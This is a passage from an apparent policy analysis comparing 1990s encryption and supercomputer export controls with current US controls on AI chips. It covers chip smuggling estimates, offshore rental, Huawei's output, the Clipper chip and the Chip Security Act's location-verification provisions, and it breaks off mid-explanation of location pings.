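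The auditors also looked at how officials chose each number. Officials set the August 2000 limit at 28,000 MTOPS because they expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available early the next year. The Federal Register's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) called this level "realistic and enforceable".

They used the same method in January 2002 and got the forecast wrong. The president's report to Congress justified the 190,000 MTOPS limit by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the ten companies the report named as suppliers and found that by May only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The prediction had come from industry, and the Commerce Department had not checked it with a formal study of foreign supply. Defense officials told GAO that the figure was based on the market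 and on what the administration thought it could control. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's military computing needs.

The government had thus raised the line too late for the Power Mac and too early for the Itanium servers.

### The new measure of 2006

In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with adjusted peak performance (APP). To calculate it, an exporter multiplies each processor's peak speed with 64-bit numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second after weighting), which allowed a total of 2.5 trillion operations per second on ordinary processors but only about 0.83 trillion on vector processors.

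The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) gives the reasons. MTOPS counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors now performed in large quantities for sound and video, so it could overstate a machine's scientific ability by up to a factor of two. It also rated clusters of cheap processors as comparable to the specialised vector machines that mattered more for national security. Officials had considered formulas that included memory or interconnect speed, but these raised problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

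Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed for Tier 3 countries since 2002 would no longer need a licence, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). GAO could not determine why officials had chosen 0.75 rather than another figure, because the agencies had not recorded how they reached it. Commerce expected licence applications to fall for a while and then rise again as technology advanced.

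A better formula could sort computers more sensibly, but a fixed limit would still age. Nvidia's A100 chip reaches 19.5 trillion operations per second with 64-bit numbers. Even at the lower weight, that counts as 5.85 weighted teraflops, nearly eight times the limit that officials set in 2006 for entire supercomputers.

### Did constant revision defeat the limits?

In *H200*, an essay on the history of export-control failures, James Lewis gives two reasons why the MTOPS limits ran into trouble. Buyers could evade them by combining chips that were below the limit, and performance rose so steadily that officials had to keep updating the numbers to match what foreign suppliers offered. Lewis expects AI chip controls to fail in the same way and to leave China with a stronger chip industry.

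The first reason has good support, although officials disagreed about how well a cluster could replace a single powerful machine. The second is right about the number of revisions but overstates the influence of foreign suppliers. The United States more than doubled its limit in January 2002, even though Japan, the other leading exporter of high-performance computers, had sold none above 85,000 MTOPS to China, Russia or India in 2001.

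Slow procedures did at least as much damage as the revisions. A law enacted in November 1997 made the government wait 180 days after reporting to Congress before it could raise the level at which exporters had to give advance notice. If computing power doubles every 18 months, computers become about 26 per cent faster during that wait. International changes took longer. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on a level of 28,000 MTOPS in December 2000, and the United States added it to its control list in March 2002 (Bureau of Export Administration, *Implementation of the Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Items Revisions*, 2002). By then the president had announced a level of 190,000 MTOPS for Tier 3.

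Officials had considered a way to avoid this. In July 1999 the White House chief of staff, John Podesta, said the administration wanted to tie the limits to products that were practically impossible to control, such as mass-market processors, instead of relying on case-by-case judgments. The Defense Department had rejected automatic indexing, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*.

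### An AI chip line after five years

Nvidia's products give a rough idea of how quickly a performance cutoff set today would age. The A100, announced in 2020, has a TPP of 4,992, and the B200, announced in 2024, has a TPP of about 36,000. That is a 7.2-fold increase in about four years, or a doubling every 17 months.

This rate may be too fast to project forward, because the B200 combines two large dies in one package, while the A100 has only one. Doubling the silicon again in every generation would take ever more power and money. Performance per die doubled about every 26 months. The table applies both rates to a cutoff set at the level of today's best chip.

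| Years after the line is set | Line as a share of the best chip, doubling every 17 months | Doubling every 26 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 73% |
| 2 | 37% | 53% |
| 3 | 23% | 38% |
| 5 | 8% | 20% |

After five years, the best chip would be between five and twelve times as fast as the cutoff allows. The real cutoff of 4,800 TPP has fallen behind in a similar way. It is 96 per cent of the A100's TPP, 30 per cent of the H100's and 13 per cent of the B200's.

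Consumer products would cross the line sooner than that. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card has about a third of the H100's TPP. If the best gaming card stays at a third of the best data-centre chip, it will pass a line set today in a little over two years at the faster rate and about three and a half at the slower one. Nvidia released the RTX 4090, which has a slightly higher TPP than the A100, about two and a half years after announcing the A100.

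A fixed key length would age by a similar factor over the same five years. At a loss of one bit of effective strength every 18 months, the key would be 3.3 bits weaker, and breaking it would cost an attacker about a tenth of the original amount. A permitted chip, however, would still run as fast as it did at the start.

### When a line is supposed to move

Whether raising a limit counts as failure depends on what the limit was for. If the aim is to keep a rival a fixed distance behind the most advanced computers, the limit has to rise as those computers improve. A government that leaves the number alone is tightening the control every year, perhaps without meaning to. But if the aim is to prevent a particular use, such as designing nuclear weapons, each increase weakens the control, because the computing power that use requires does not grow when Intel releases a faster chip.

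The MTOPS limits at first partly reflected both aims. In 1996 officials said that strategic uses became significant at 10,000 MTOPS, and in 1999 they set the civilian limit for Tier 3 above that level. A 2001 Energy Department study cited by GAO found that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be significantly useful to China's nuclear weapons designers. The limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS the next year. By 2006 the Defense Department described a narrower purpose. It told GAO that controls could not prevent an adversary from doing military research on computers, only limit access to the most efficient and reliable machines. For that purpose, raising the limit was routine maintenance. GAO replied that another country might still have military uses for a computer the United States had outgrown.

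Several writers on AI chips treat revising the thresholds as routine. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes technical thresholds as always imperfect but feasible, and recommends monitoring and renegotiating them. Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, is much more critical of the current controls, but proposes either regular updates with standing technical advice or a sliding scale that rises with performance. Triolo is a partner at a consultancy and wants American companies to keep a presence in the Chinese market, which a rising threshold would help them do.

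This reply works if the line is meant to restrict only the most advanced chips. It is weaker if a model of a given ability is dangerous no matter who has it, because the chips needed to train or run that model do not become safer when better ones appear. A sliding scale would also need more rules. If the line were a fixed share of the best available chip's performance, for instance, Nvidia could raise it by releasing a faster chip, and officials would have to decide whether a package with two dies counts as one chip or two.

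## Does it matter that chips cannot be copied like software?

Strong encryption had to leave the United States only once, because anyone with a copy of PGP could make more. A smuggled AI chip can't be copied, so each additional chip has to be smuggled too. If the key-length limits failed because software is easy to copy, their failure is weak evidence that chip controls will fail too.

### A cipher and a chip compared

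| | Strong encryption software | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one more copy | Almost nothing | About $25,000 for an H100 |
| Cost of crossing the line | A longer key, with hardly any extra computing | A new design and an advanced factory |
| Producers | Hundreds of companies in dozens of countries | A few designers, most of whom use the same Taiwanese manufacturer |
| Leakage that defeats the purpose | One working copy | Thousands of chips for one large training run |

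The H100 price of $25,000 comes from an alleged smuggling case in Epoch AI's study of chip smuggling, *Diversion and resale* (2026), which lists 10,000 chips at $250 million. Two labs that share a chip each get less computing from it, whereas the first owner of the encryption program PGP lost nothing when someone else copied it. Partial enforcement is therefore worthwhile for chips, because stopping half of the smuggled chips cuts the smuggled supply by about half.

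Nvidia's H20 has much of its arithmetic circuitry switched off, just as exported browsers had their strongest encryption switched off. The Fortify patch restored those browsers to full strength, but a chip maker can disable circuits permanently in the factory, and nobody has publicly shown how to restore an H20 to the speed of an H100. A Chinese company that wants a faster chip therefore has to buy, rent or make one.

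Eric Young needed only a computer and Netscape's published specification to write the encryption library SSLeay. AI chips are harder to make because so few companies supply the tools. According to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025), a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Each machine costs more than $100 million. Under American pressure, the Dutch government blocked a sale to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which would otherwise have received its first machine in 2019.

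How much leakage matters depends on the government's aim. If it wants to stop every Chinese lab from training a model like DeepSeek's V3, the controls have failed once a few thousand chips reach one buyer. They can tolerate much more leakage if the aim is only to keep China's total computing power far below America's. Smugglers also have to keep bringing in new chips as old ones fall behind, whereas a good cipher from 1991 could stay in use for decades.

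A trained model is a file, so unlike a chip, it can be copied. DeepSeek published V3 for anyone to download, and people can copy it as easily as PGP. They still need chips to run it, but far fewer than DeepSeek needed to train it. A chip control can therefore limit who trains models, but it has much less effect on who can use a model that its developer has released.

### How many chips have smugglers moved?

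Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers. The central figure is about a third of China's total and 3 per cent of the world's. The study combines two methods:

1. It adds up alleged cases of chips leaving the legal supply chain, which come to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowers the total for false or overstated allegations and raises it for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000.
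2. It multiplies the number of Chinese resellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. The median is about 700,000.

The first method's estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Each known chip stands for four if that share is 25 per cent, the study's central assumption, and for ten if it is 10 per cent. The researchers based the 25 per cent partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. They put the upper end of the range at 80 per cent in the main text but 60 per cent in a note.

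Other estimates are close but not independent. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. The analyst Aqib Zakaria extended that figure to 452,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI took much of its reseller method from CNAS.

Two cases account for about 90 per cent of the documented total, and companies or defendants dispute parts of both. In March 2026 US authorities arrested a co-founder of Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, a briefing from a British research institute, he and two colleagues allegedly diverted $2.5 billion worth of servers through Taiwan and Southeast Asia and used dummy equipment to pass audits. The indictment alleges that most of the servers went to China, but specifies only $510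 million worth that did. Days later, prosecutors brought a separate case over a $170 million scheme.

The other large case is Megaspeed, the Singapore company that rented chips to Chinese firms. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia's auditors could find only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If no chips are missing, the documented total falls by about 40 per cent. Epoch AI had allowed that none of these chips may have gone to China.

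Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that he saw no evidence of AI chips being diverted to China. The later indictments make that position hard to defend, although most of the allegations remain unproven. Grunewald also notes that the servers in the Super Micro case, which reportedly went to a company in Bangkok, would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, when all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

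Even successful smuggling raises the price of chips. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices are perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China.

### The argument from trade statistics

On 4 December 2026 the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis argued that public trade data make large-scale smuggling undeniable. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) starts from the fact that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a product was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped. A Taiwanese server shipped through Malaysia therefore appears as Taiwanese in China's figures but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's.

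This accounting difference makes the ratio of 75 weak evidence by itself. The trade category also covers ordinary servers, which companies can legally sell to China, and those widen the gap too if they pass through a third country.

The prices are better evidence. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, roughly the price of a server with eight of Nvidia's recent chips. The average rose sharply in 2026 and exceeded the average for servers going to the United States. Licensed H200s should not explain this, because the easier licensing policy covers only direct exports from the United States. Nanos and colleagues put the value of the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy servers containing 220,000 chips. If they were all B200s, they would have the computing power of about 500,000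 H100s, close to what Epoch AI estimates for all of 2025.

SemiAnalysis also says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have ended up in China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that total would equal roughly a million H100s. The firm sells much of its supporting data to subscribers, which makes the figure hard for others to check.

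Juniewicz compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with smuggling, but it does not identify the chips.

Counts limited to documented transactions are far lower. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the non-profit investigative group C4ADS, identified 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes bought for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade records from 2023 to 2025 showed another 50 shipments, worth $13.4 million, diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Kondi considers these figures almost certainly too low, because they include only chips that the documents name.

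| Source | Period | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | Resellers and their sales | 140,000 chips |
| Zakaria | To end of 2025 | Projection from the CNAS figure | 452,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | Alleged cases and reseller sales | 660,000 H100-equivalents |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | Malaysian and Chinese customs data | About $3 billion |
| Nanos and colleagues | 2026 | Customs data and server prices | At least about $11 billion |
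| Kondi | 2023 to January 2026 | Named chips in public records | About $15 million |

The evidence points to large-scale smuggling, but it does not show that the controls have had no effect. Epoch AI separately estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. That estimate seems to leave out smuggled chips. Adding 660,000 H100-equivalents for them, which is a large amount relative to China's total but small relative to the world's, would raise the share to between 8 and 9 per cent.

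Suppliers can also close a smuggling route themselves. According to a Korean press report cited by Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use a chip without owning it or bringing it into China. Fortune (2025) describes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data. They planned to train models on Nvidia chips there and take the finished models home. The chips could stay in Malaysia, where the export controls allowed them, because the data and models could cross the border as files.

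Large companies did the same. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres. Tom's Hardware explained that American rules allowed this if the company that owned and managed the chips complied with the controls.

Nobody knows exactly how much computing power Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60 per cent to China's computing power. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of the computing power available to China. Both estimates are rough because cloud companies do not have to publish what each customer uses.

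Evidence from the models has the same limitation. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reported that researchers had found traces of Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, in Chinese models. Such traces could show which chip a developer used, but not whether the chip was in China or in another country, such as Singapore.

A government can order a data centre to cut off a customer who rents its chips, but it cannot recall a smuggled chip or a copied program. A Carnegie Endowment analysis (2026) suggests that American officials may have had reasons to leave cloud access open. It let them see what Chinese technology companies were doing, kept customers for American cloud services and gave Washington something to withdraw later.

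The November 2026 rule on total data-centre performance partly withdrew it. It is unclear how far the rule reaches inside the United States, because it works through exports and transfers of chips. The Carnegie Endowment had pointed out in May that selling chips to a company that operates in the United States is not an export, even if the company has a foreign parent. Cutting off a customer also does nothing about models the customer has already trained and downloaded.

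### Huawei and the foreign supply of chips

Huawei is the closest counterpart to the foreign companies that sold strong encryption in the 1990s. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* names Huawei's Ascend 910C as the best Chinese AI chip and calls Nvidia's H200 "marginally more powerful", which understates the difference. By SemiAnalysis's figures from April 2025, the 910C performs about 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads memory at 3,200 gigabytes per second. The H200 is about 27 per cent faster at arithmetic and 50 per cent faster at reading memory, and Nvidia's B200 does nearly three times as much arithmetic as the 910C.

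Huawei plans to release two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 960, in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips as it targets* (2026). The training version is now due three quarters of a year earlier than previously planned, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). The specifications Huawei gave in 2025 imply a TPP of about 16,000 for the 960, roughly the same as the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022.

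Quantity is a bigger problem for Huawei than speed. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* cites estimates that Chinese companies' production capacity was 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2 per cent in 2027. The Commerce Department expected Huawei to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while China legally imported about a million downgraded Nvidia chips in 2024. Huawei admitted in September 2026 that it could not meet demand, according to Peddie.

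Even Huawei's own processors depended partly on a leak in export controls. AI Frontiers reports that a shell company obtained more than 2 million chips for Huawei from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC until 2024. Each Huawei 910C processor combines two of these chips, so they could have supplied up to a million processors, about five times Huawei's expected output for 2025.

On these figures, Chinese chips are too few to make the controls pointless, but the controls may be building an industry that eventually will. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) reports that Chinese makers had 41 per cent of China's AI server market in 2025, and that Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 per cent in 2022 to 55 per cent. The Straits Times (2026), in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, adds that the company is exploring sales in countries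 such as Malaysia and Egypt and links its chips into large clusters to make up for their lower speed.

Both sets of figures can be right. Huawei can gain customers in China, where American controls keep out Nvidia's best products, while its output grows more slowly than Nvidia's worldwide. China has also banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres, as Tom's Hardware noted, so the American controls are not the only cause of Huawei's gains there.

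The two readings also concern different controls. Limits on chip sales give Huawei customers, much as the key-length limits helped the German company Brokat win European banks. Limits on manufacturing tools restrict how many chips Huawei can make for those customers. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips if it could have bought EUV machines. The United States had no equivalent to the tool limits in the 1990s, because it could not stop foreign programmers from getting computers.

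*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* finds little evidence that a performance gap caused by export controls will last long. But its capacity figures suggest that the gap in quantity will keep growing at least until 2027. How long that lasts depends mainly on whether China can build its own advanced chipmaking tools, which takes much longer than copying a cipher.

Chinese labs have so far done better than the supply of chips would suggest. In July 2025 AI Frontiers judged that the controls had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models, though they might have made it harder to serve many users. It also cited media reports that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips might be unused, often in badly run data centres. If so, some developers were short of chips because other organisations held chips they weren't using.

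### Combining permitted parts

A limit on a single product invites buyers to combine several permitted ones. In encryption this was extremely effective. Triple-DES builds a strong cipher from 56-bit DES in three steps:

1. The sender encrypts the message with one 56-bit key.
2. The sender runs the DES decryption procedure on the result with a second key, which scrambles it further because the key is different.
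3. The sender encrypts that result with a third key.

The sender does three times as much computing. An attacker who knows part of the original message can take a shortcut by storing the result of the first step for every possible first key, then working backwards from the encrypted text with every pair of the other two keys. This still requires storage for 2⁵⁶ results and about 2¹¹² trials, which is about 72 quadrillion times as many as trying every key for a single encryption.

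Even a 40-bit cipher, applied three times with separate keys, takes about 2⁸⁰ trials to break with the same shortcut. That exceeds the 75-bit strength that Blaze and colleagues considered the minimum in late 1995. The 1992 criteria's ban on passing data through two ciphers was therefore well founded. The ease of combining ciphers probably also helps explain why the 1998 rule was stricter on 56-bit encryption chips and toolkits than on finished products.

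A thousand chips give at most a thousand times the computing power of one, and usually less, because they spend time waiting for one another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls are based on the assumption that officials can prevent buyers from combining weaker chips, but give officials no way to do so.

The H20 shows how large the penalty can be. The table compares 2,048 H100s, the number of chips in DeepSeek's run, with enough H20s to reach the same combined TPP. The H20 price, roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent, is calculated from Epoch AI's report that China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s.

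| | H100s | H20s | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 2,048 | About 13,700 | 6.7 times |
| Rated power of the chips | 1.4 megawatts | 5.5 megawatts | 3.8 times |
| Price of the chips | $51 million | $168 million | 3.3 times |

Using more chips also requires a larger network. Training is most commonly divided so that each chip processes part of the data and then exchanges its results with the others. Each chip sends about the same amount however many there are, so 6.7 times as many chips produce about 6.7 times as much traffic and need correspondingly more links and switches.

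Larger clusters also break down more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it recorded 419 unplanned interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If H20s failed at the same rate per chip, an H20 cluster with the same total TPP would be interrupted about every 28 minutes.

These penalties apply to training. They are much smaller for running finished models, where the H20's fast memory helps.

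Huawei makes a similar trade-off with its own chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 Ascend 910Cs and outperforms Nvidia's system of 72 Blackwell chips by about two-thirds, according to SemiAnalysis's 2025 estimates. But it uses 3.9 times as much power, or 2.3 times as much per operation. It also needs about 6,900 optical modules to connect the chips, while Nvidia's system uses copper cable.

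A state-backed company with plenty of electricity can afford to pay three or four times as much for a training run the size of DeepSeek's. But there may not be enough permitted chips for the largest runs. To match a cluster of 100,000 H100s, a company would need about 670,000 H20s, nearly half of the H20s China bought before the April 2025 restriction.

Combining weak chips is also easier to detect than layering weak encryption. A triple-encrypted message is about the same size as one encrypted once, and an eavesdropper may not be able to tell them apart. A company that combines hundreds of thousands of weak chips needs a large building and a power connection of several hundred megawatts.

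## What happens when crossing the line requires a built-in feature?

In the 1990s the US government offered to ease exports of strong encryption if products included a built-in way to obtain the keys. The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced AI chips to show that nobody has diverted them to China or another embargoed country. Nvidia has cited the Clipper chip, the best-known failure of that 1990s effort, as a reason not to build government controls into its products.

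### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T planned to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES. The FBI feared that it would be unable to tap buyers' calls, so the government offered AT&T a chip that had stronger encryption but whose keys officials would hold. AT&T agreed to use the chip, called Clipper, and the White House announced it on 16 April 1993.

The NSA designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and kept it classified. Its 80-bit keys were long enough, by Blaze and colleagues' later estimates, to resist even an intelligence agency. Police access worked as follows:

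1. Each chip had a serial number and a permanent secret key. The National Institute of Standards and Technology held one half of the key and a division of the Treasury held the other. Neither half was any use alone.
2. For each call, the two devices agreed on a temporary key. The sending chip encrypted the temporary key with its permanent key, added its serial number and a 16-bit checksum, and encrypted the whole packet with a key common to all Clipper chips.
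3. The receiving chip checked the packet and refused to decrypt the call if the checksum was wrong.
4. Police with a court order opened the packet with the common key, read the serial number and asked both agencies for their halves of the permanent key. They could then recover the temporary key and listen to the call.

Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in the third step and published it in 1994 as *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. The checksum is only 16 bits long, so about one random packet in 65,536 will pass. A user could generate random packets, test them on their own chip and send the first one it accepted. The chip at the other end would decrypt the message as usual, but police who opened the packet would find a meaningless serial number. On a prototype card with a closely related chip, the search took 42 minutes on average, which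 is too long for a telephone call but practical for files and email.

The flaw let users keep the government's strong cipher while escaping the government access that the chip existed solely to provide. Outsiders still couldn't listen in, because they would have had to break an 80-bit key.

In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80 per cent of Americans opposed the Clipper chip. The administration made escrowed products easy to export, but a foreign company had little reason to buy a telephone when two American government offices held its keys. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of AT&T's devices, but hardly anyone else ordered any.

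### Lotus Notes and the 24 bits

Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, accepted narrower access in January 1996. Foreign customers of its Notes office program had complained about their 40-bit keys. Version 4 gave them 64-bit keys, the same length American customers received, but the foreign edition encrypted 24 of those bits with an NSA public key and attached the result to each message.

The NSA could decrypt the 24 bits with its private key and search for the other 40. Anyone else had to search for all 64, which takes about 17 million (2²⁴) times as much work. The 250 workstations that Ian Goldberg used in 1997 would have needed about five and a half hours on average for the 40-bit search and more than 10,000 years for the 64-bit one.

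The design came closer than any plain key-length limit to encryption that only one agency could break. It depended on the NSA keeping a single private key secret, since anyone who stole it could reduce every foreign customer's protection to 40 bits. The cryptographer Adam Back later extracted the matching public key from the program and found that it listed its owner as "Big Brother" and the organisation as "MiniTruth", references to George Orwell's Nineteen Eighty-Four.

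Lotus had announced the arrangement openly, but many customers missed it. In November 1997 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that the United States held part of the keys to Swedish users' Notes email. Those users included all 349 members of parliament and about 15,000 tax officials. The foreign edition was more secure than its predecessor against other eavesdroppers, but its security was unchanged against the NSA, one of the eavesdroppers that mattered to a foreign parliament.

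### The offer to companies that promised key recovery

The administration's third attempt left the keys with private companies. For two years, it would let vendors export 56-bit products if they filed plans for key recovery. IBM and about ten other companies had already formed the Key Recovery Alliance to work on common methods, and several dozen vendors filed plans. Many of these vendors probably cared more about exporting 56-bit products immediately than about selling key recovery later.

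In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They did not discuss whether governments ought to have access. They asked what would follow from the access officials wanted, which was to readable text within two hours, at any time of day and without the user's knowledge. Their main objections were these:

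- Key recovery creates a second way to read a message, and the user cannot control or even watch it.
- The organisations that store recovery keys become valuable targets. A thief or a bribed employee could expose many users at once.
- Secure systems often delete temporary keys after a conversation, so that a later theft reveals nothing. Key recovery has to preserve some way of rebuilding them.
- A worldwide system would have to serve thousands of recovery agents and police forces, millions of users and hundreds of billions of temporary keys. Nobody had run anything similar, and even small encryption systems often contained serious mistakes.

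The paper also explained why customers would not pay for the feature. A business might want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee died or left, but it had no use for a spare key to a telephone call or a message in transit, because the sender could send the message again. Police mainly wanted access to communications, whereas the commercial demand that officials hoped to build on was for spare keys to stored files.

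Other governments were unenthusiastic about key escrow. The United States wanted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to endorse it, but the OECD's March 1997 guidelines on encryption let each member decide on access to keys. That October the European Commission warned that such rules could stop law-abiding people from protecting themselves without stopping criminals from using encryption.

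The offer ran out on 31 December 1998, and the government allowed 56-bit exports without asking for anything in return. By then Deep Crack had broken DES, so permission to export it was a poor reward for redesigning a product. In June 1998, a federal advisory committee had failed to finish a key-recovery standard even for the government's own use. Meanwhile, vendors in countries without such a rule could sell 128-bit products with no key recovery.

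### Two versions of the Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is stricter than the 1996 offer. A company that declined key recovery could still export 40-bit products, but a company that makes advanced AI chips would have to comply to export them at all. The requirements have changed considerably. The table compares the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June 2026, which Representative Bill Huizenga proposed adding to the House defence bill.

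| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | 3A090, 4A090 and related entries | 3A090, 4A090, 5A002.z and related entries |
| Chips not designed or marketed for data centres | Covered if they fall under those entries | Excluded |
| Duty | Location verification on every covered product before export | A mechanism that reliably shows whether a product has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
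| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Accepted mechanisms | Software, firmware, hardware or physical, if they verify location | Site audits, company attestations, location pings, or others that Commerce accepts |
| Kill switches | No clause | Commerce is not to read the Act as directing it to require them |
| Waiver | None | Possible, partly on the ground of foreign supply |

The data-centre exclusion matters most for gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4090 is fast enough to fall under 3A090, so it would have needed location verification under the first text but not under the June text, even though buyers can adapt such cards for servers. The June text also excludes central processors, network switches and any chip inside the United States.

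One of the added entries, the ".z" paragraph of ECCN 5A002, covers encryption products that also meet the AI chip thresholds. ECCN 5A002 is the encryption entry that still uses the 56-bit line. Many AI servers encrypt data, so they can fall under both the encryption and AI chip controls.

The listed mechanisms give exporters several ways to comply. An American cloud company could certify that it controls, repairs and disposes of the chips in its own foreign data centres. Commerce may set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could accept that certificate while demanding pings from a small reseller in Malaysia. The audits are the weakest option. Rehman objects that they need only be "periodic", which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. He argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are. The alleged use of dummy servers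 to pass audits in the Super Micro case suggests that this problem arises in practice.

The June text gives Commerce more discretion in other places too. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable", while the June text requires it to the extent consistent with recommendations that Commerce itself would write. The 2025 bill ordered a study of further features, including workload verification (checking what kind of computation a chip is running) and ways to change how smuggled chips function. Commerce would have had to require any features it found appropriate. The June text no longer names those two features, and under it Commerce "may" require improvements.

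Commerce could grant the waiver only if it finds that the requirement places an undue burden on American competitiveness, that the requirement is inconsistent with national security, and that the government's other export powers have failed to deal with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rule. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis at least 30 days beforehand. Unlike Executive Order 13026, the June text requires officials to assess foreign products every year, though they could still decline to grant a waiver.

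### The bill in December 2026

The bill is likely to reach the president as part of the defence act that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 Senator Jim Banks's office (2026), in *Tech*, reposted a news report that the Senate's main package of amendments would include it along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. The first would ban sales of the most advanced chips to China for 18 months, and the second would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment.

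As of August, the White House and the technology industry opposed all three (Chalfant, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, 2026). On 21 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to the bills. He had not signalled his support before, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and that Bloomberg expected the final defence text within days. On 4 December the Chip Security Act was therefore close to passing but not yet law, and its final wording could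 still differ from the June text.

### How a location check works

The June text describes location pings as verification through a "trusted landmark server", a computer whose position the verifier knows. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a message.
2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key of its own, which proves which chip answered.
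3. The server measures how long the reply took and works out how far away the chip can be.

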